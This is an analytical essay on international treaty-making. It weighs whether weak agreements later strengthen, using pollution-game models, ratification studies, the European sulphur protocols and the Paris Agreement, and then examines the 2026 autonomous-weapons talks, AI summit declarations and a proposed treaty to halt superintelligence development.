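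The September round produced no consensus either. Negotiators were still discussing which germs count as "pathogens with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. One of the agreement's original architects was more worried about delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November the French ambassador for global health, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). By the middle of that month, governments had again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

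WTO members took the other course with their fisheries agreement, bringing the easier half into force while they argued about the rest. If the pandemic talks miss their May 2027 deadline as well, governments may consider opening the main text for signature without the annex. Some preparations for a pandemic could then start sooner, but poorer countries would give up their main leverage for securing a promise of vaccines.

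## Do weak agreements grow stronger?

If governments open the Pandemic Agreement for signature without its annex, poorer countries will have to bet that the annex follows. Every ambitious state that accepts a weak text makes a similar bet that it will be strengthened later. In the two-period example, a state with a 60% chance of winning a strong text by holding out should still accept the weak one if the chance of strengthening it later is above about 22%. Nobody has measured how often weak treaties become stronger, so any estimate has to come from indirect evidence.

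### Why agreements tend to be small or shallow

No world government can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does at least as well inside as outside, given how the others would respond if it left. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such agreements improve little on no cooperation when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, concluded that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but that what counts as small ranges from fewer than three to 200 or more, depending on the problem.

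*Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004) uses a model that shows why. As a simple example, suppose ten identical countries share the same air. Each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, including itself. Cutting q units costs the country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gains. In a treaty with n members that aims for the best joint result, each member cuts n units, because every unit benefits n members.

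Three countries can sustain such a treaty. They cut 3 units each and the other seven cut 1 each, for a total of 16, so a member gains 16 − 4.5 = 11.5. If one left, the remaining two would cut only 2 each, the total would fall to 12, and the country that left would also gain 12 − 0.5 = 11.5, so it has no reason to leave. With four members, staying is worth 22 − 8 = 14 and leaving is worth 16 − 0.5 = 15.5, so a member would leave.

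Finus then lets the members agree to smaller cuts. If they make only half the cut that would be best for the group, each saves less by leaving, so more countries stay.

| Target, as a share of the members' joint best | Members that stay | Cut per member | Total cut by all ten countries | Gain per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | – | – | 10 | 9.5 per country |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 |
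| 50% | 6 | 3 | 22 | 17.5 |
| 35% | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 28.9 |

If all ten aimed for the best joint outcome, they would cut 100 units and gain 50 each, but any of them could gain 81.5 by leaving. Finus and Maus (2008) likewise conclude in *Modesty May Pay!* that modest targets can explain higher participation and more successful treaties, but cannot achieve the best possible outcome. However, Finus notes that countries starting with no agreement could settle on a modest scheme that is worse than an ambitious one, but thinks this unlikely.

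The model supports accepting a weak agreement, but not as a step toward a stronger one. If the ten countries later raised their target from 35% to 50% of the joint best, four would leave and the total cut would fall from 35 to 22. Cheaper technology would increase cuts more effectively than a higher target. If cutting pollution cost half as much, every cut in the table would double and no member would leave. But a country outside any treaty would also cut 2 units instead of 1, so part of the increase would have happened without the agreement.

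Adding members to an agreement may be easier than strengthening its target. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* (2022) presents a model in which a group whose members cooperate only partly can start small and become large. In that model, broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave everyone better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones.

### Starting with a few committed states

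States usually keep their treaty promises, but that may only be because they choose treaties that require little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They compare governments to a school orchestra that still makes few mistakes after losing most of its rehearsals, because it has switched to easier music. On this view, high compliance doesn't show that negotiators could safely ask for more.

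In one model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. A cut of 5% will hold if each country would respond to cheating by abandoning the treaty for two periods. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and so need longer punishments. Even the threat of abandoning the treaty forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A weak agreement can therefore become much stronger only if its penalties grow too.

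Trade policy fits this prediction. Under the old world trade rules, the country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed on deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member opposed it. In arms control, the SALT II agreement of 1979 had no such penalties and let both superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. The later START agreement also had no penalties, but it cut the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30%. Downs and colleagues doubt this was a true exception, because the Soviet Union was collapsing. Their cases show that depth and enforcement often grow together, but not which makes the other possible.

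The same three political scientists, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, propose in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that states build agreements in sequence, starting with the most committed. Suppose eleven states choose a common limit on pollution by majority vote. If all of them join at the start, they adopt the limit preferred by the sixth most ambitious state, but if the five most ambitious start alone, they adopt the stricter limit preferred by the third. The five can then admit other states once those states are willing to accept strict rules. The paper tests the idea on the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

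Whether it helps to exclude states from a treaty depends on whether all members must follow the same rule. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, drops the assumption that they must and gives an example with five states. Without a treaty, four of them pollute 1 unit each and the fifth pollutes 2, for a total of 6.

| Treaty | Pollution by the first four states | Pollution by the fifth | Total |
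|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fifth state | 1.47 | 2.00 | 3.47 |
| With the fifth state | 0.84 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

The fifth state makes a smaller proportional cut than the others, but even that benefits them enough that they will cut more in return. This strengthens the case for tiered obligations. However, Gilligan's result depends on the assumption that no treaty goes ahead if an invited state refuses, and real treaties seldom work that way. Without that assumption, the fifth state would not join, because it would be better off outside a treaty among the other four.

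Starting with a few members makes most sense when they all need the same rule, as with a shared currency. Other states also need a reason to join later. The cluster munitions ban began with strict terms among willing states, and eighteen years later the states with the largest stockpiles still haven't joined.

### What ratification records show

If deeper treaties attracted far fewer members, strengthening a weak treaty would probably drive some away. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested whether depth reduces participation in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They read each text, recorded whether it had certain features, and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006. Their estimates account for the type of problem and how long each treaty had been open.

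| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Enforcement | +6%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Aid for any member | +79% |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% |

Numerical targets deterred countries, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. Requiring unanimous decisions also made no clear difference, which is surprising if governments fear that a majority will later impose stricter rules on them.

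The figure for aid to developing countries implies about seven and a half times as many ratifications, which is too large to take literally. Bernauer and colleagues point out that treaties needing both rich and poor members are also the most likely to offer aid. They think they have probably underestimated how much targets deter countries from ratifying, since negotiators may drop the targets that would keep most governments from joining. Many of the enforcement clauses may also have been too weak to deter any country.

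The count also gives a tiny island state the same weight as China. A treaty that lost one country in a hundred could lose a third of the emissions it was meant to control.

Spilker and Koubi reach a less hopeful conclusion from a similar set of treaties. They followed the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000, and found that "hard" treaties deter ratification, as do national rules that require a legislative supermajority, like the one in the US Senate. Their study follows countries over time, whereas Bernauer and colleagues compare totals at one date. Together, the studies suggest that depth reduces participation somewhat, though perhaps less than negotiators fear when the treaty also offers aid.

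Large groups of states may find it easier to agree on deep commitments once they have a first agreement. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups negotiating their first trade deal want too many different things to agree on deep commitments, but that this obstacle should disappear in follow-up deals. That would favour accepting a weak agreement first. The argument may not apply to climate treaties, however, because countries that stay out still benefit from a cooler climate, whereas members of a trade deal can deny outsiders market access.

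Most of this research compares the terms of different treaties rather than one treaty's terms before and after a review. It can help estimate how many members a treaty might lose if its terms were stronger, but not how often members agree to strengthen a treaty.

### A laboratory test of pledge and review

Many weak agreements rely on review to make them stronger. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested a simple version of review with 39 groups of five students in Germany. Each student received five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each. Each chip contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Above 50 chips, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100.

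A red chip beyond the fiftieth therefore cost its owner €1 and was worth €0.45 to each player on average, or €2.25 to the group. Everyone gained if all contributed, but each player did better by letting only the others contribute.

The students chose a group target, then announced individual pledges, then contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Some groups had no grades. In the others, the students graded one another from 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end.

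Review raised students' proposed targets and pledges more than their contributions. Students who expected grades after the pledges or at the end proposed group targets about 13 chips higher than students without grades. Pledges also rose in all three kinds of graded group, although the evidence for this was weaker. Contributions rose most, by 19%, in groups that gave grades at the end, which reduced the average risk of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%. The evidence for that rise is borderline (P = 0.112), and the other two timings had no clear effect on contributions.

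Free riders mattered more. Barrett and Dannenberg counted the players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer in all had 1.66 such players on average, while the eleven groups that reached 75 had almost none. The other players cut back too when they saw how little these players had given. A review that shows which states are lagging can therefore discourage the states that have been keeping their promises.

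Unlike the students in the experiment, governments answer to voters, number far more than five, and see one another's efforts less clearly. The experiment also had only one round of pledges, so it could not test whether players who kept modest promises would later make bigger ones. Still, it suggests that rising pledges are poor evidence of rising effort.

### Europe's sulphur treaties

The European air pollution convention started as a weak agreement and later gained strict rules. In the 1970s, sulphur from power stations and factories was drifting across borders and acidifying lakes in Scandinavia. Norway and Sweden wanted firm limits, while Britain and West Germany resisted. The convention that governments signed in Geneva in 1979 did not require them to cut emissions by any particular amount, but it supported a shared monitoring network that traced how much of each country's sulphur fell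 at home and how much on its neighbours.

West Germany changed its position in 1982, after alarm about damage to its own forests. Three years later, members adopted a protocol in Helsinki under which each country that joined would cut its sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out. In Oslo in 1994, members agreed on a second sulphur protocol with a different target for each country, based partly on how much acid its surroundings could absorb. Britain joined this time and promised to cut its emissions by 80% by 2010. A protocol adopted in Gothenburg in 1999 added limits on other pollutants, and governments tightened it in 2012.

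On paper, the convention went from no targets to very demanding ones in fifteen years, but its effect on emissions is much less certain. The countries in the Helsinki Protocol had promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%, and by 1993 they had together cut them by more than half. Britain, which had refused to join, cut its own by roughly a third. Since members easily exceeded the target and a country outside the treaty reached it too, the target probably required little more than countries would have done anyway. Finus cites separate studies of the Helsinki and Oslo protocols, which found that both required smaller cuts than would have been best for the countries as a group.

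Other changes lowered emissions at the same time. Britain replaced much of its coal with natural gas in the 1990s, and heavy industry collapsed in Eastern Europe after 1989. In 1988, the European Community passed a law, enforceable by its court, that limited emissions from large power stations. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues, since much of the enforcement came from outside the air pollution treaties.

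The convention may still have helped. Its network gave governments evidence that they were damaging their own land as well as their neighbours', and its regular meetings gave them a place to act when their views changed. When West Germany turned from opponent to advocate within a few years, it did not have to start new talks.

### The Paris Agreement

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments relied much more openly on later strengthening. Each country chooses its own climate pledge and must submit a new one every five years, and each pledge should go further than the last. The agreement obliges countries to make pledges and report on them, but not to fulfil them. Experts examine each country's reports, and every five years the members assess their progress together in a "global stocktake", which they first completed in 2023.

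The Paris Agreement's design attracted nearly every country, including China and India, which had no emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026.

Projected warming has fallen since 2015. The first pledges pointed to a rise of about 3°C to 3.5°C by the end of the century, according to the UN Environment Programme. Its report of November 2025 gave these figures:

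| Assumption | Projection in 2024 | Projection in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries fully carry out their pledges | 2.6–2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| Countries continue existing policies | 3.1°C | 2.8°C |

Little of the latest improvement came from new pledges. Changes in method accounted for about 0.1°C of it, and the programme expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. By the end of September 2025, months after the deadline, only 60 members, accounting for 63% of the world's emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035. As in the experiment, pledges have changed more than actions. Emissions were still rising in 2024, and the United States missed its own target for 2025.

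Cheaper technology explains much of the better outlook. Electricity from new solar farms cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010. German subsidies and Chinese factories started that fall, and more than half of it came before the Paris Agreement. In 2020 China promised to have at least 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030. It reached that level in 2024, six years early, so the pledge was probably easy to keep.

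The agreement may in turn have encouraged the technology. A company is more likely to build a battery factory if it expects most governments to restrict fossil fuels, much as DuPont resumed its search for CFC substitutes when it expected regulation. Nobody can measure this effect directly because, as Barrett and Dannenberg point out, we can't observe what emissions would have been without the treaty. Paris may account for some of the fall in projected warming, but not all of it.

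### What happens if nobody agrees

A review clause sets a date or procedure for strengthening an agreement later. Clauses that look alike have very different effects when some members refuse to strengthen the agreement.

| Type of clause | Example | Result if members cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to seek stronger rules | The draft cluster munitions protocol | The weak rules continue |
| New national pledges on fixed dates | Paris Agreement | Each country sets its own level |
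| A scheduled cut that only a large majority can stop | Montreal Protocol | The rules tighten |
| Expiry unless members add further rules | WTO fisheries agreement | The rules lapse |

Under the first type, a state that opposes stronger rules can block them by doing nothing. Under a scheduled cut, that state must find allies to stop it, which makes later strengthening far more likely. But a reluctant state may then reject the original treaty, as in the two-period example. The Paris Agreement avoids that objection by letting each government decide for itself, so its review has little power over a government that doesn't want to do more.

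### Easier problems

The ozone and sulphur treaties both became much stricter, and supporters of modest first steps often cite the Montreal Protocol. Sulphur, like CFCs, came from a fairly small number of sites, and industry could afford to reduce it. Countries that cut sulphur also protected their own forests and lakes. These treaties may have become stricter because the problems were manageable, not because starting weak is a good strategy.

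Suppose governments sign twenty weak treaties, ten on problems that are cheap to fix and ten on problems that are expensive to fix. They later strengthen eight of the first ten but only one of the second ten. Overall, 45% of the treaties are strengthened, but a state negotiating over an expensive problem should expect only a 10% chance that its treaty will be.

Bias can also make starting weak look worse than it is. Governments can often agree on strict rules at once when a problem is easy, so a weak first text may be a sign that the problem is hard. Agreements that start weak would then have a worse record than those that start strong, even if starting weak did no harm. A fair test would compare weak agreements with failed talks on equally hard problems, and none of these studies does that.

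A state therefore needs an estimate for problems like its own, with similar costs and opponents. With a 60% chance of getting a strong text by waiting, the ambitious state in the earlier example should accept the weak text if it believes the 45% figure and refuse it if it believes the 10% figure.

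## Who objects to international AI agreements, and why?

In November 2026, nearly a hundred governments that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons accepted a much weaker text because the alternative was no text. Governments have discussed these weapons for longer than almost any other use of AI, so the talks are good evidence of which states object to AI rules and why.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

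An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The person who launches it probably won't know whom or what it will strike, or when and where. For example, a drone might patrol a road and attack any vehicle its software classified as a tank.

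Observers disagree about how far armies already use such weapons. The Red Cross calls them a reality, but NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that people still control the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, though very remotely.

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Most supporters of a new protocol want two tiers of rules, which would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The obligations would differ by type of weapon instead of by country. In the version the Red Cross has recommended since 2021, states would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those designed to attack people. States could keep others, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles, but would have to supervise them and limit their targets and where and how long they are used.

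The depth of such a treaty depends on where governments draw the line between the tiers. Some governments would ban only weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Using those weapons is already illegal, so the ban would change little. In 2022 China proposed an even narrower category of "unacceptable" weapons. A weapon had to have five features at once to qualify, including that nobody could stop it after launch. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a government could support this ban and give up almost nothing.

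### What states wanted in September

A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on a list of possible provisions on autonomous weapons, and adopted it by consensus in early September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) credits the list with describing what an autonomous weapon is and affirming that the law requires human judgement and control. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on late changes that removed references to ethics and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The changes also removed references to design and development, so a treaty based on the list might cover only how armies use the weapons.

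Human Rights Watch still thought the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria's delegate agreed but complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

The following week, CCW members met to prepare for their November review conference. The first four rows below draw on the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting. The American position comes from NPR's account of the conference itself.

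| Government | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol, as soon as possible |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support that preserves the September consensus |
| China | Further development of rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to all |
| Russia | More discussion within the CCW, but no new restrictions |
| United States | Five years to discuss optional guidelines |

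Russia argued that humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons, that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law was written for decisions made by people. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that a commander remains accountable for an attack but that "you cannot hold a machine accountable". So both sides agree that the law applies, but they disagree about whether a commander who cannot foresee the target can comply with it.

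Hinds also made an objection that would apply however well the weapons worked. She called letting an algorithm decide who lives and dies "a moral red line". Someone who holds this view has reason to refuse a treaty that regulates weapons aimed at people rather than banning them, because it would legitimise those weapons.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The seven states did not say which weapons the protocol should ban. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, told states to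 reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Support for negotiations looked overwhelming. On 29 October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted no. Support had grown even though the request was stronger than the previous year's, when 156 states backed asking the experts to finish their list "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

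But the 163 votes were not for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW members. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that this includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding text. The treaty's supporters may have had two thirds of the CCW's 128 members, or 86 states, but the CCW decides by consensus.

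The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked delegates for a binding text with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). Russia delayed the start by blocking the agenda. Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) that diplomats had expected Russia to object to the custom of letting observers such as the European Union speak.

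The most detailed account of the bargaining that followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly setting out existing law |
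| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts, presumed to be a protocol |
| Later that night | Negotiate | The same, without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized negotiations of any kind. By 2:00 the majority had given up the promise of a binding text. Russia then objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the majority gave those up too.

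Løvold writes for a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International, and the meetings he described were closed to the public. But his account of the result matches those of news organisations that have no position on the treaty. The experts now have until 2028 to write the instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

### Half full or half empty

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons a "significant achievement", although she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" (both in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Associated Press, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called the result a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced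 in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

The officials and the campaigners were partly using different comparisons. The experts' previous task was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Their new task is to write the instrument itself by a set date. This goes slightly further than the old task but falls far short of what Schialer had proposed four weeks earlier, and of the binding rules within a year that the Red Cross wanted.

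The campaigners had asked states to refuse a text like this one, but none did. Austria had told the September meeting that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", but it then accepted a text that was close to one. In 2011 Austria and Mexico were among the states that opposed a weak protocol on cluster munitions, so they do sometimes refuse a text they find inadequate.

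This time they had no treaty of their own to protect, and a mandate for talks, unlike that protocol, does not authorise any weapon. The experts' old mandate was about to expire, so refusing the new one would have ended their work. Negotiators told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing. It also leaves them free to start talks elsewhere.

The drawback is two more years without rules. The mandate has a deadline but no penalty for missing it, and Russia and the United States can each block a binding text in 2028 as they did in 2026. In the simple model described at the start, a state content with the present situation accepts nothing stronger, and the final wording nearly fits that prediction.

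The majority had one source of leverage. It could have threatened to move the talks to the General Assembly, where it could negotiate by majority vote, as supporters of the nuclear ban did. Russia presumably prefers talks in which it has a veto, since it had told the September meeting that taking the subject to another forum would be "counterproductive". Belgium had warned in October that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW. Even so, Russia didn't accept the word "negotiate", perhaps because it expected to stay out of any treaty written elsewhere.

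A treaty among willing states would still restrain its members' armies, but it would do less to stop the weapons from spreading. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some of them.

### Summits and declarations

Outside the weapons talks, governments have mostly dealt with AI through voluntary declarations. These require so little that nearly every state could sign them without giving anything up, yet the United States, Britain and China have each refused to sign at least one.

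| Declaration | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| AI in general, Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| Military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| AI in general, New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, which called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, warned the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments, when China was about to sign the statement. A British government spokesperson made the opposite complaint, that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or do enough about national security.

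The United States appeared to reject the statement as too strong, and Britain as too weak. But critics suspected that Britain mainly wanted to stay close to the new American administration, though the British government denied this. A year later in New Delhi, Britain signed another broad, voluntary declaration, and this time the United States signed too. Britain may have preferred the new wording, but vagueness alone was evidently not enough to make it refuse.

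The summit in A Coruña, Spain, was the third in a series on military AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its principles. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain from shared limits but fears accepting limits that its rivals ignore. Stop Killer Robots (2026) dismissed the expected result as "unenforceable guidelines". The United States had endorsed the texts of both earlier summits and China had endorsed the first, but neither endorsed this one. None of the three texts was binding, so the burden of complying can't explain why the two countries stopped.

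### Who should write the rules?

The American government often objects to the forum. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel writes reports and cannot impose a duty on anyone. An American diplomat nevertheless called it "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, a complaint that weakening the panel would not have answered.

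Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had told the Security Council the previous September that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the point in New Delhi, at the summit where the United States signed the declaration. Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration gave no international body power over American companies.

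This opposition is fairly new. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States itself proposed a General Assembly resolution on safe AI, and a few months later China proposed one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Both passed without a vote. On autonomous weapons, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the General Assembly's 2024 resolution. The United States joined them in 2025. The change of government in Washington explains these shifts better than any change in what the texts required.

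China prefers to handle AI governance through the UN, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. He warned that AI could become "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's stated aims include wider access to the technology, which the United States has restricted by limiting exports of advanced chips. Access is a separate issue from how strict safety rules should be, so China could find a treaty's safety rules acceptable and still reject the treaty because the chip restrictions remained.

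The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same month, objected that international bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced standards for facial recognition and surveillance. An agreement could avoid the first objection by requiring less and the second by being more precise, but neither change would resolve the objection to Chinese influence.

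The United States and China have reached some agreements despite their rivalry. Their officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to want a machine to make those decisions, so the commitment required little change from either. It also needed no new institution and no third country's consent.

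Governments have disagreed over how much to require in at least one binding AI agreement. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. The United States, an observer in the talks, wanted to limit the duties to public authorities, while others wanted to cover private companies too. The final text lets each party choose whether to apply its duties to companies directly or deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures". It also exempts national defence and does not require states to apply the convention to national security. The United States, Britain and the European Union all signed. Campaigners called the convention too weak, but the governments that had wanted broader duties accepted it.

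### Campaigners, laboratory staff and companies

The strongest demands for stricter rules come from people outside government. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developing it was safe and the public strongly supported doing so. By that standard, a treaty that only required companies to test their models or report accidents would be far too weak, and some of the statement's signatories might think it legitimized dangerous work.

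Some people who build AI also want governments to intervene. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. An employee who fears an unsafe race has good reason to prefer a common rule, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris AI summit a "missed opportunity" because it gave too little attention to the risks of fast-improving systems.

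Companies and investors disagree about international limits on AI. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency that could inspect the most advanced AI projects, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. Later that year the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. People who hold this view think even a perfectly enforced global limit would do harm, so they would not support a stronger or weaker version.

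None of these people can block a treaty themselves, but they matter if they persuade a government to do it. The campaigners on autonomous weapons failed to. After the conference Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's founder, complained to the Associated Press that states had "agreed it is sufficient to just talk about the issue". Public support may not help much either. In a poll for his institute, 94% of British respondents favoured an international treaty to control AI weapons, according to Løvold, but few governments lose an election over diplomatic wording such as the choice between "negotiate" and "elaborate".

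### Is this opposition from both sides?

Russia and the United States really did object to the strictness of the autonomous weapons text, since they accepted the mandate once the majority removed the words they disliked. But strictness can't explain why the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel, which imposed no requirements.

States that object to AI agreements as too weak are much harder to find. Austria and its allies asked for stronger terms in September and November, but both times accepted less than they had asked for. Britain's refusal in Paris is the nearest example, though a doubtful one. So far, governments have mostly objected that agreements are too strong, or have been divided by rivalry and disputes about which forum to use. Opposition from both sides appears only when campaigners are included.

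This may be because the texts so far have done so little. A state that wants strict rules loses almost nothing by signing a declaration or agreeing to more talks, but it would have more to lose from a weak treaty. If the experts on autonomous weapons produce a draft in 2028 that permits systems designed to attack people, the states that share the Red Cross's moral objection will have the same reason to refuse it as opponents of the cluster munitions protocol had.

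A single government could easily object to an advanced AI treaty as both too strong and too weak. The United States might think a limit on training powerful models was too strict for its own companies and too hard to enforce in China. China might think the same limit would preserve an American lead. Each would be objecting to how the treaty treated the other, as the US Senate did over climate in 1997. Countries without leading AI companies would have a different reason to find a treaty too weak. An accident could harm them as much as anyone, and they would depend on the treaty to restrain other countries' companies.

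## How could an agreement on advanced AI win both sides?

A treaty can protect those countries only if it restrains the developers who could harm them. If one unrestrained developer anywhere can endanger everyone, advanced AI is a weakest-link problem, and a treaty with a hundred members may achieve little if one careless state stays out.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) hold roughly this view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, developers in another country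 would probably catch up within a couple of years. On this view, most of the provisions that brought reluctant states into other treaties are dangerous here, because each lets some state do less.

### Is one careless developer enough?

One argument against treating AI this way is that very few states could be the careless one. MIRI itself says this in a post about countries that stay out of its proposed treaty. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could therefore stop other countries from getting enough chips to train a leading model in a reasonable time. The treaty would need every state that has many chips or could make them, but most states are not in that group.

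The list may grow, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would not require developers to report runs below 10²². At that rate, in a little over four years, a developer could use fewer than 10²² operations to train a model that takes 10²⁴ today, and would not have to report it. The draft restricts research to slow this decline, but it cannot directly stop research in countries outside the treaty. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

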